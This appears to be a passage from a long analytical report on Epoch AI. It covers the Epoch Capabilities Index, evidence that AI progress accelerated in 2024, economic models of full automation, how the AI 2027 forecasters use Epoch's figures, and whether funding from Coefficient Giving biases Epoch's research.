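The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on which family of models the researchers use to measure *k*. The middle column of this table converts *k* to index points.

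| Family | Gain from 10x more compute | Less compute needed each year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | About 10 points | 5x (2–10x) |
| Llama 2 | About 11 points | 4x (1–10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | About 7 points | 20x (7–50x) |

If compute contributes little, better methods must have contributed a lot, which is why Llama 3.1 gives such a high figure. Ho and colleagues found that result suspicious but had no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be 4–5x.

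Algorithmic progress did not necessarily speed up from 2.7x to 6x a year. The 2024 paper covered only the initial stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect better data and reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent improvement. The two estimates also have overlapping intervals. Still, a forecaster who replaces 2.7x with 6x and assumes that compute grows 4.5x a year will expect effective compute to grow 27x a year instead of 12x.

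### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden speed-up, such as one caused by AI doing AI research. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models and let the computer choose the date where the lines met. The lines met in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times the earlier rate.

This result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold of 2x. When they ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. They therefore recommended treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

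Later work strengthened the evidence that progress had sped up. An Epoch AI data insight found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. The analysis extended the index back to December 2021, though Epoch warned that scores from before 2023 were highly uncertain. Epoch also noted that growth in METR's time horizons, which come from different tests, sped up by 40% in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures of ability, including METR's and a new index of mathematics tests. It found that the trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index and some of the other measures changed when reasoning models arrived.

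Epoch AI's published scores show how much progress has sped up. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 137 in September 2024, a rise of about 7 points a year. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162, a rise of about 15 points a year. Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year comes from a line through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026.

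The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but the first ones came out about five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. That estimate may be too early because it is based on so few record-setting models. Another possible cause is that developers had begun to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ho and colleagues considered what someone would have predicted by extending the trend at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. That forecast would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Simple extrapolation can therefore be too cautious, and most of Epoch's readers in 2024 had more reason to worry about a slowdown in data or chips than about progress outpacing the trend.

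### The records of November 2026

Epoch's trend line, calculated from data as of 1 September 2026, gives 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, scored 174, at the top of the interval. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

Part of that lead may come from changes in the index. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new models or results, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 points, and by November its score was 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point shift, the model was only about two or three months ahead of the September trend.

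Small differences between leading models mean little. Fable 5 took the record in June by less than one point over GPT-5.5 Pro, while the 90% interval for each model was about six points wide. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that models typically kept it for seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been luck, but the rise of more than 35 points since 2024 is far too large for luck to explain.

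### What the index cannot measure

The index's scale is arbitrary, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Epoch compares this to IQ. A steady rise on the index can also correspond to explosive growth in something else. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

That relationship has not held up well. The paper's formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher, which implies almost five doublings, to about 84 hours. METR's highest figure for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it is good reason not to rely on the paper's forecast of a 17-week horizon by October 2028. Ho and colleagues called the forecast naive and gave it a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

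A single score for a model also doesn't show what it is good at. Claude models do better on software tests than their overall ability predicts, and worse on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Epoch now calculates separate scores for some subjects. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, with 170 points, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster interested in automated AI research might care more about the software score.

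The index has the same faults as the tests it combines. Many of those tests cover mathematics, coding or reasoning, and few resemble ordinary work. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch sees some evidence that companies whose models anyone can download do this more. Faulty questions make models look less capable, and the paper's 38 benchmarks included both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

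Other problems come from the way Epoch combines the tests. If someone split a benchmark in half and entered both halves, its influence would double without adding any information. New benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because there are few good scores to place them on the scale. Developers also report results selectively, though Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent ones to limit the effect.

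None of these faults obviously explains why scores started rising twice as fast in 2024. Developers may have trained harder for benchmarks from that year on, but METR's time horizons also started growing faster. The index is therefore good evidence that AI began improving faster at the kinds of task found in benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about jobs, because the two models at the top of the index both failed the workplace test described earlier, from Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

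### What full automation would do to the economy

Some of Epoch's boldest conclusions are about how fast the economy would grow if AI could do almost any job. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could cause *explosive growth*, meaning growth about ten times faster than today's. The world economy doubles in 23 years if it grows 3% a year, but in less than three years if it grows 30% a year.

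Their main argument uses a standard formula from economics:

output = technology × capitalᵃ × labour¹⁻ᵃ

If capital and labour both double, output doubles. A larger economy can also pay for more research, which improves technology. If technology also improves by 10%, output rises by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2, and investors can spend the extra income on more capital and labour. This loop does not run today because investors cannot produce more workers the way they can build more machines. AI that could replace workers would remove that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu added that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and that automating many jobs within a short time would itself cause a burst of growth.

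Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. One serious objection is that a few tasks may still need people. If a product takes 100 hours of work and AI does 90 of them instantly, the remaining ten hours limit the increase in output to tenfold. They thought most of the objections would probably not prevent explosive growth on their own. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody could be highly confident of it.

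This review gives economists who expect AI to add a percentage point or two to growth reason to expect more. Erdil helped write it, and two years later he argued that full automation was probably 20 years away. The two positions are compatible because the review gives no date.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu did try to estimate a date, using a method they called the *Direct Approach*. They asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not distinguish from a person's, even in a text as long as a scientific paper. A model that could write such a paper from start to finish could presumably do much of the intellectual work behind it.

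Every token gives a reader a little evidence about whether a person or a model wrote the text. The better the model predicts human writing, the less evidence each token gives:

tokens needed to tell the difference ≈ evidence required ÷ avoidable error per token

For odds of 100 to 1, the evidence required is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. A perfect judge needs about 460 tokens if the avoidable error is 0.01 per token in the same units, and 4,600 if it is 0.001. The formula described earlier, which relates avoidable error to parameters and tokens, then gives the compute needed to reduce the error enough. Human judges are less observant than a perfect judge, so they need longer texts and the model needs less compute.

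Barnett and Besiroglu regarded the result as an upper limit, because there might be more efficient ways to build a model that does the same work. An online calculator combined the method with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, and gave a median date of about 2033 for transformative AI, 12 years earlier than the median in Erdil's essay. The method is outdated in one respect, because developers now get many of their gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks rather than for imitating human text. It also assumes that a model that can write like an expert for long enough can do an expert's job, which a scaling formula cannot establish.

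GATE, an economic model Epoch released in March 2025, connects these two lines of work. In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to do a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, and the higher output funds more investment. Users can change the assumptions and compare the results.

GATE is best known for implying that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI. That is almost a quarter of the world's yearly output and about 25 times what the industry was spending on buildings and equipment in 2026. The figure is so high because automating most work would be worth far more than $25 trillion, and because the model calculates the best plan for someone who knows the returns in advance, whereas real investors don't know whether they will ever get their money back. The model does make very rapid investment more expensive, but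 evidently not by enough to rule out a sum that no financial market could supply.

Epoch's staff flagged this problem in the 2025 essay on lead times. GATE is useful for showing how investment and automation could reinforce each other, and the $25 trillion figure suggests how much people might gain from full automation, but neither is good evidence of how soon full automation will happen.

### How AI 2027 and its successors use Epoch's numbers

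The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within a year. The project's separate forecast of how quickly that could happen cites Epoch's research.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. A pace of 65% would move the scenario's year of rapid change to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, unless research done by AI made up for the slowdown.

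The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year. In April 2026 it moved them earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than expected. It also used Epoch's company revenue data, which showed that Anthropic's sales were still growing about tenfold a year.

The August forecast used the Epoch Capabilities Index in a way that made AI progress look slower. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted when an *Automated Coder* would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. They started from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The average estimate had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the speedup minus 1, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

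But the later survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models on the index. Lifland and colleagues judged that Anthropic had been unusually far ahead at the time, and lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo estimated five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

The correction makes a large difference. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. AI's contribution, which is the speedup minus one, would have to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. That would take less than nine months if each doubling took two months, 15 months if each took 3.5, and 21 months, or until May 2028, if each took five. After weighing this against other methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and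 Lifland January 2030.

Three months later the project shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

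METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive of their three models had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | The current pace of progress | July to September 2027 |
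| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Staff surveys | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does | Anthropic's ratings of its own work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point of ability | Epoch Capabilities Index, with staff surveys or METR's findings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes a software-only singularity | 2027 |
| The project's full model | Only simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

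Only one of these methods uses Epoch's index directly, and the estimates from the others still range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Two of those others also draw on Epoch's work, to a smaller and less visible extent, through the scale on which Anthropic rated its tasks and the estimate of software progress in the project's full model.

The project therefore used Epoch's numbers to establish how fast AI had been improving, but moved its forecast towards 2027 mostly because of METR's evidence. That evidence concerns one company, and Anthropic withheld much of it from the public. The index cannot yet confirm the acceleration independently. A single record at the edge of the expected range could reflect a faster trend, an unusually good model or a recalculated score. If AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast, and this shows up in benchmark scores, the index should soon rise by about 24 points a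 year instead of 14. A year of data would make that difference easy to see, but the project forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher might arrive sooner.

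## What Epoch's record shows about bias from funding

The AI Futures Project used Epoch's numbers to forecast that AI could overtake human researchers in 2027, while Epoch published Erdil's argument that full automation was about 20 years away. Epoch's more sceptical work looks like evidence against critics who accuse its main funder, Coefficient Giving, of buying alarm about AI. How good that evidence is depends on what each critic claims.

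### The critics and the replies

In October 2023, Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy also funded policy institutes directly. It gave RAND $5.5 million that April to study risks from advanced AI, and had given a technology think tank at Georgetown University $97 million in two grants.

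The critics in Politico objected mainly to what this network talked about. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI already causes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asked what evidence supported the predictions of catastrophe. Both also thought that licensing rules, which some grantees favoured, would protect large AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies through its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

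Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that many of its grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe, and that neither Open Philanthropy nor its grantees were acting for profit. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and the Georgetown think tank both said they controlled their own research.

According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These donors include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt considers Open Philanthropy by far the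 largest donor and calls the groups a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her research in November 2025 and went further, calling the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and arguing that its money had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll can't show that donations caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

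Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests of his own. By April 2026 he had left his government post and launched a political fund for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the criticism of safety funding, but concedes that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. Neither side's interests show that its claims are false.

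As applied to research, the criticism rests on three premises:

- The funder prefers alarming conclusions.
- The people it funds know this and want to keep its money.
- Their findings therefore lean towards alarm.

No critic states the argument in quite this form, but if Epoch is a counterexample to anything, it is to this argument. Each premise can be compared with what Epoch and its funder have done.

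### What the funder wants from Epoch

Coefficient Giving's grantmaking depends on when advanced AI will arrive, as Luke Muehlhauser told Epoch AI, so bad forecasts would cost it money. It considers advanced AI dangerous, but that doesn't mean it wants to hear from Epoch, which mostly studies how fast AI is progressing, that progress is fast.

Suppose a funder can pay either for quick projects, which help only if powerful AI arrives within five years, or for slow ones, such as training new researchers, which help only if it arrives later. If the true chance of an early arrival is 30%, slow projects have a 70% chance of being useful. A forecast that puts the chance of an early arrival at 70% would lead the funder to choose quick projects, which have only a 30% chance.

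Muehlhauser's team takes its numbers from the same Epoch reports that everyone else reads, so it would be hard for a funder to get accurate numbers for itself while the public got frightening ones.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for work by people who doubt its premises. It funded the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which published the sceptics' very low estimates of the risk alongside the worried group's. In late 2024 a member of its AI governance team wrote that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. The same person cited Epoch as an example of spending on basic knowledge rather than advocacy. The team member's claims are the funder's description of itself, but anyone can check the forecasting project.

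Coefficient Giving's financial interests are mixed. It is expected to be one of the two main channels for donations from people who grew rich on Anthropic and OpenAI shares, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn already have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Donors with wealth in AI gain when investors expect fast progress and may lose if alarm leads to strict regulation, so they would have a financial reason to like forecasts of rapid growth but not warnings of disaster.

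### Whether grantees fear for their money

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from outside Epoch. Several AI and biosecurity researchers would speak only anonymously for Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (December 2023) because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who gave her name, said her former superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks. She said the explicit aim was to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre answered that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that it did not work on existential risks.

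The two accounts conflict, and Connell's is one person's word. But what she describes is plausible and hard to detect. In her account, the pressure came from managers who guessed what the funder wanted, so there may be no record of an instruction from the funder.

Epoch had as much reason to worry as the Johns Hopkins centre. In 2025, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.4 million, counting only gifts whose size was stated, which was far less than it spent. Without Open Philanthropy, it would have had to raise a lot of new money or cut most of its work. That spring, its staff did several things that a nervous grantee would avoid.

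### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced that they were founding Mechanize, a company that aims to enable the full automation of the economy. It would build simulated workplaces in which AI could practise people's jobs. The founders cited the total wages of the world's workers to show how large the market was.

Many people who worry about AI were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Another X user thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into work on more powerful AI.

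Some complaints were about the company itself, because faster automation would leave less time to make AI safe. Others were that Epoch's donors, who had given money to reduce the risks of AI, had in effect paid the salaries of researchers who now wanted to speed up AI. One critic asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent donations. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on effective altruism's main online forum, so readers there could easily have assumed that it shared their concerns. It also reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which looked to some like approval.

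Epoch's defenders said that it had never promised to share those concerns and that donors had received the research they paid for. Barnett in particular had long been open about his doubts.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed at Epoch but published his own opinions. He expected near-total automation of society by about 2045. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%, and he worried less about a violent takeover than about power concentrating and people gradually losing control of their affairs. On balance he wanted AI to develop faster. One reason he gave was that some of his older relatives might live to benefit if explosive growth came in 10 years, but not if it took 20.

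When others pressed him on the trade-off, he said he would not accept a 100-year delay to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He said he would seriously consider it if the delay made the risk 100 times smaller. He added that he did not think anyone really faced such a choice.

Sevilla said that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learnt more. He said his opinions were not Epoch's and that his staff held many different ones. He wanted the work to be useful to people who disagreed with him, and pointed out that *AI 2027* relied heavily on it. Critics seized on his remark that he "selfishly" cared about his family. He replied that he had passed up chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work did more good, and that most people care most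 about those closest to them.

A director who feared his main funder is unlikely to have written this in the same month as an $8.5 million grant from it. Sevilla had also said in January that slowing AI down would be a mistake. So the second premise probably doesn't hold for Epoch's leadership. It could still hold for junior researchers, who have less freedom to annoy a funder and whose views are less visible.

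The dispute did create pressure, from people who thought Epoch was not alarmed enough. Some wanted organisations like Epoch to hire people who shared their values, and others wanted funders to look harder at what a grantee's staff believed. If Open Philanthropy had taken that advice and stopped funding Epoch, other grantees would have learnt to keep opinions like those of Epoch's staff to themselves.

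### How much the later grants prove

Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch after the dispute. In October 2026, a year and a half later, it made its largest grant to Epoch, $22.7 million. The April 2025 grant is much weaker evidence, because the funder had probably decided on it before Erdil's essay and the Mechanize announcement appeared that month.

Even the later grant settles less than it may seem to. Suppose that a funder that punishes unwelcome views would still renew a useful grantee's money 60% of the time, and that a funder that doesn't would renew it 90% of the time. These percentages are invented. Someone who at first thought the two kinds of funder equally likely would then revise the chance that this one punishes dissent to:

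0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4, or 40%

Renewed funding would be strong evidence that a funder tolerates dissent only if funders that punish dissent nearly always withdrew their money. Pressure from funders is usually milder than that.

A determined critic could also argue that the October grant rewarded Epoch for moving closer to the funder's own views. By then Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu had left, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had become a standard input to forecasts of very fast progress. Erdil's 20-year forecast and the argument about lead times, two of the most bearish pieces Epoch has published, were also signed essays, which the funder could regard as personal views rather than Epoch's.

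A critic who thinks funding biases Epoch's work would also have to explain some of its formal work. Epoch's 2022 paper forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, and the following April Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million, its largest grant up to then. Epoch also published its negative report on the board game only three months before the $22.7 million grant.

Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch after Epoch published unwelcome work, which is evidence against the idea that the funder punishes such work. The continued funding doesn't show why Coefficient Giving made each grant.

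### Which way Epoch's mistakes went

Most of Epoch's clearest mistakes understated progress, the opposite of what we would expect if funding had biased its findings towards fast progress. The 2022 paper underestimated the stock of text, and Epoch missed benchmark faults that made models look weaker than they were. Burnham's FrontierMath estimate and the board-game report also soon looked too pessimistic. The main exception is GATE's estimate that the optimal investment is $25 trillion, which Epoch's own staff questioned.

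This test is somewhat unfair to the critics. AI progress sped up in 2024, so anyone who extended earlier trends was likely to predict too little progress, whoever funded them. But forecasters could also predict too much, as the AI Futures Project did for 2025.

A larger problem is that Epoch has published a lot about how fast AI is advancing but very little about how dangerous it is, which is also part of what the critics mean by alarm. Slow progress doesn't imply low risk. Sevilla, for example, puts near-total automation at 2045 and the chance of a bad outcome at 15%. Epoch's forecasts therefore can't show whether the funder's money led other grantees to exaggerate the danger.

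Raji and Venkatasubramanian complain that money has drawn attention to distant, speculative AI and away from the systems people already use. Epoch is hardly a counterexample to that complaint, because even an essay arguing that full automation is 20 years away draws attention to full automation.

### Choosing whom and what to fund

A funder can change what the public knows without influencing any study's results. If it pays for 20 studies of how AI might cause a catastrophe and two of how AI discriminates against job applicants, readers will come across ten times as much research on catastrophe and may conclude that it is the bigger problem, even though every study is honest.

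This is selection rather than pressure, and it fits most of what Politico's sources described better than pressure does. Robin Hanson, an economist who used to be an effective altruist, told Politico that many people in technology disagreed with the movement but had no funding or organisations to help them argue back. Another researcher said that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk in the first place.

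Funders can also select people for their beliefs. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship later run by Horizon would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Both organisations told Politico that they did not screen candidates for their views on long-term AI risk.

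The funder has let Epoch's staff choose most of their subjects. About 92% of its money was general support, which Epoch can spend as it likes. The rest was for specific purposes, mainly the data centre tracker.

The tracker may be a small example of selection by funders. In January 2026 Epoch AI was seeking donors for three studies, on whether running AI models would keep getting cheaper, whether training data would become scarce, and how widely people were adopting AI. All three could turn up reasons to expect slower progress or smaller effects. No donation has been listed for any of them since, but in March Coefficient Giving paid $2.74 million for the tracker, which mostly documents rapid growth. This evidence is weak, because Epoch could have paid for the studies out of general support and may never have asked Coefficient Giving for them.

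Selection probably matters more in the choice of grantees. Epoch described its work as forecasting transformative AI when Open Philanthropy first funded it. Researchers who thought such AI would never come would have been unlikely to start a group like that, let alone ask Open Philanthropy to support it.

Selection could also explain Weiss-Blatt's map. Groups funded by these donors tend to be alarmed about AI, but the donors may look for people who are already alarmed. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt described Stop AI, a handful of protesters who expected AI to kill everyone. The group had no wealthy backers and described itself as poor. This shows that people can reach the most extreme conclusions without donations, though one such group can't show that donations make no difference.

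A single grantee can't represent Coefficient Giving's whole portfolio either. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and Epoch's $47.8 million is about 0.7% of that. Epoch's share of the AI funding is larger, because much of the total went to global health, but Epoch isn't the only large AI grantee. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36.6 million in one grant in November 2025.

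Epoch's record is a single exception, so it can refute the claim that this funder's money always biases research towards alarming conclusions, but not the claim that it often does.

### The board, the clients and the stocks

In January 2026 Epoch AI listed four board members: Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Half of them, Davidson and Cotra, did research earlier in their careers for Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder. Both are well-known experts on how quickly AI might transform the world, so Epoch had good reasons to want them. But people who have worked together often agree on which questions matter, and that agreement can influence an organisation without anyone giving an instruction.

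The links extend to the companies that Epoch measures. According to Politico, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, though he held no financial interest in the company. Three years later, Anthropic's models led Epoch's index. Other companies' models have led it too, and Epoch publishes the scores behind the rankings, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing favouritism.

The best-documented case of a funder limiting what Epoch told the public involves an AI company. OpenAI's contract with Epoch at first kept the company's sponsorship of FrontierMath secret. No comparable case involving Coefficient Giving has come to light, and both it and Epoch publish its grants.

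AI companies generally benefit from high scores and from forecasts of continued growth. Google DeepMind paid for the bullish *AI in 2030*. Epoch has a similar incentive because it invests in AI and semiconductor stocks, though it doesn't say how large those investments are.

A funder that wanted to create urgency, clients that wanted to attract investors and a portfolio of AI stocks would all benefit from reports of fast progress. These incentives therefore do little to explain why Epoch published its more bearish work. Its bullish findings deserve closer checking. The most important one is that progress has accelerated since 2024, and METR found the same using different tests.

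### What evidence would settle it

Published papers and a list of grants can't separate pressure from selection, because both happen before anything is published. Other records could:

| Evidence | If the funder's wishes bend findings | If the funder selects people and topics | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and unpublished results | Staff shelve or soften reassuring results more often | Staff treat both kinds of result alike | Staff treat both kinds of result alike |
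| Rejected proposals | No clear pattern | The funder turns down equally good proposals from sceptics more often | Sceptics do as well as others |
| Groups with other funders | They give less alarming answers to the same questions | They ask different questions | Questions and answers are similar |

Epoch could produce the first kind of evidence by listing each project at the start and later recording whether it published the result, and if not, why. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. Coefficient Giving would have to supply the second kind, with the applicants' permission. Rejections would still need careful interpretation. In 2024, a member of its AI governance team warned that it declines most of the proposals it sees, often because another funder suits them better, and that outsiders usually guess the reasons wrongly.

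Comparisons with other groups are easier, and one already exists. Epoch's founding paper, which Open Philanthropy partly funded, reported slower growth in training compute than researchers at OpenAI, a company with an interest in AI's growth. But the paper also used far more data, so the difference may not be due to funding. A proper test would need many such comparisons, chosen before anyone knew the results.

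The October 2026 grant creates another opportunity to test for bias from funding, because it may be large enough to cover several years of work. If worry about the next renewal has been holding researchers back, they should report unwelcome findings noticeably more freely over the next year or two, then become more careful again as the money runs low.
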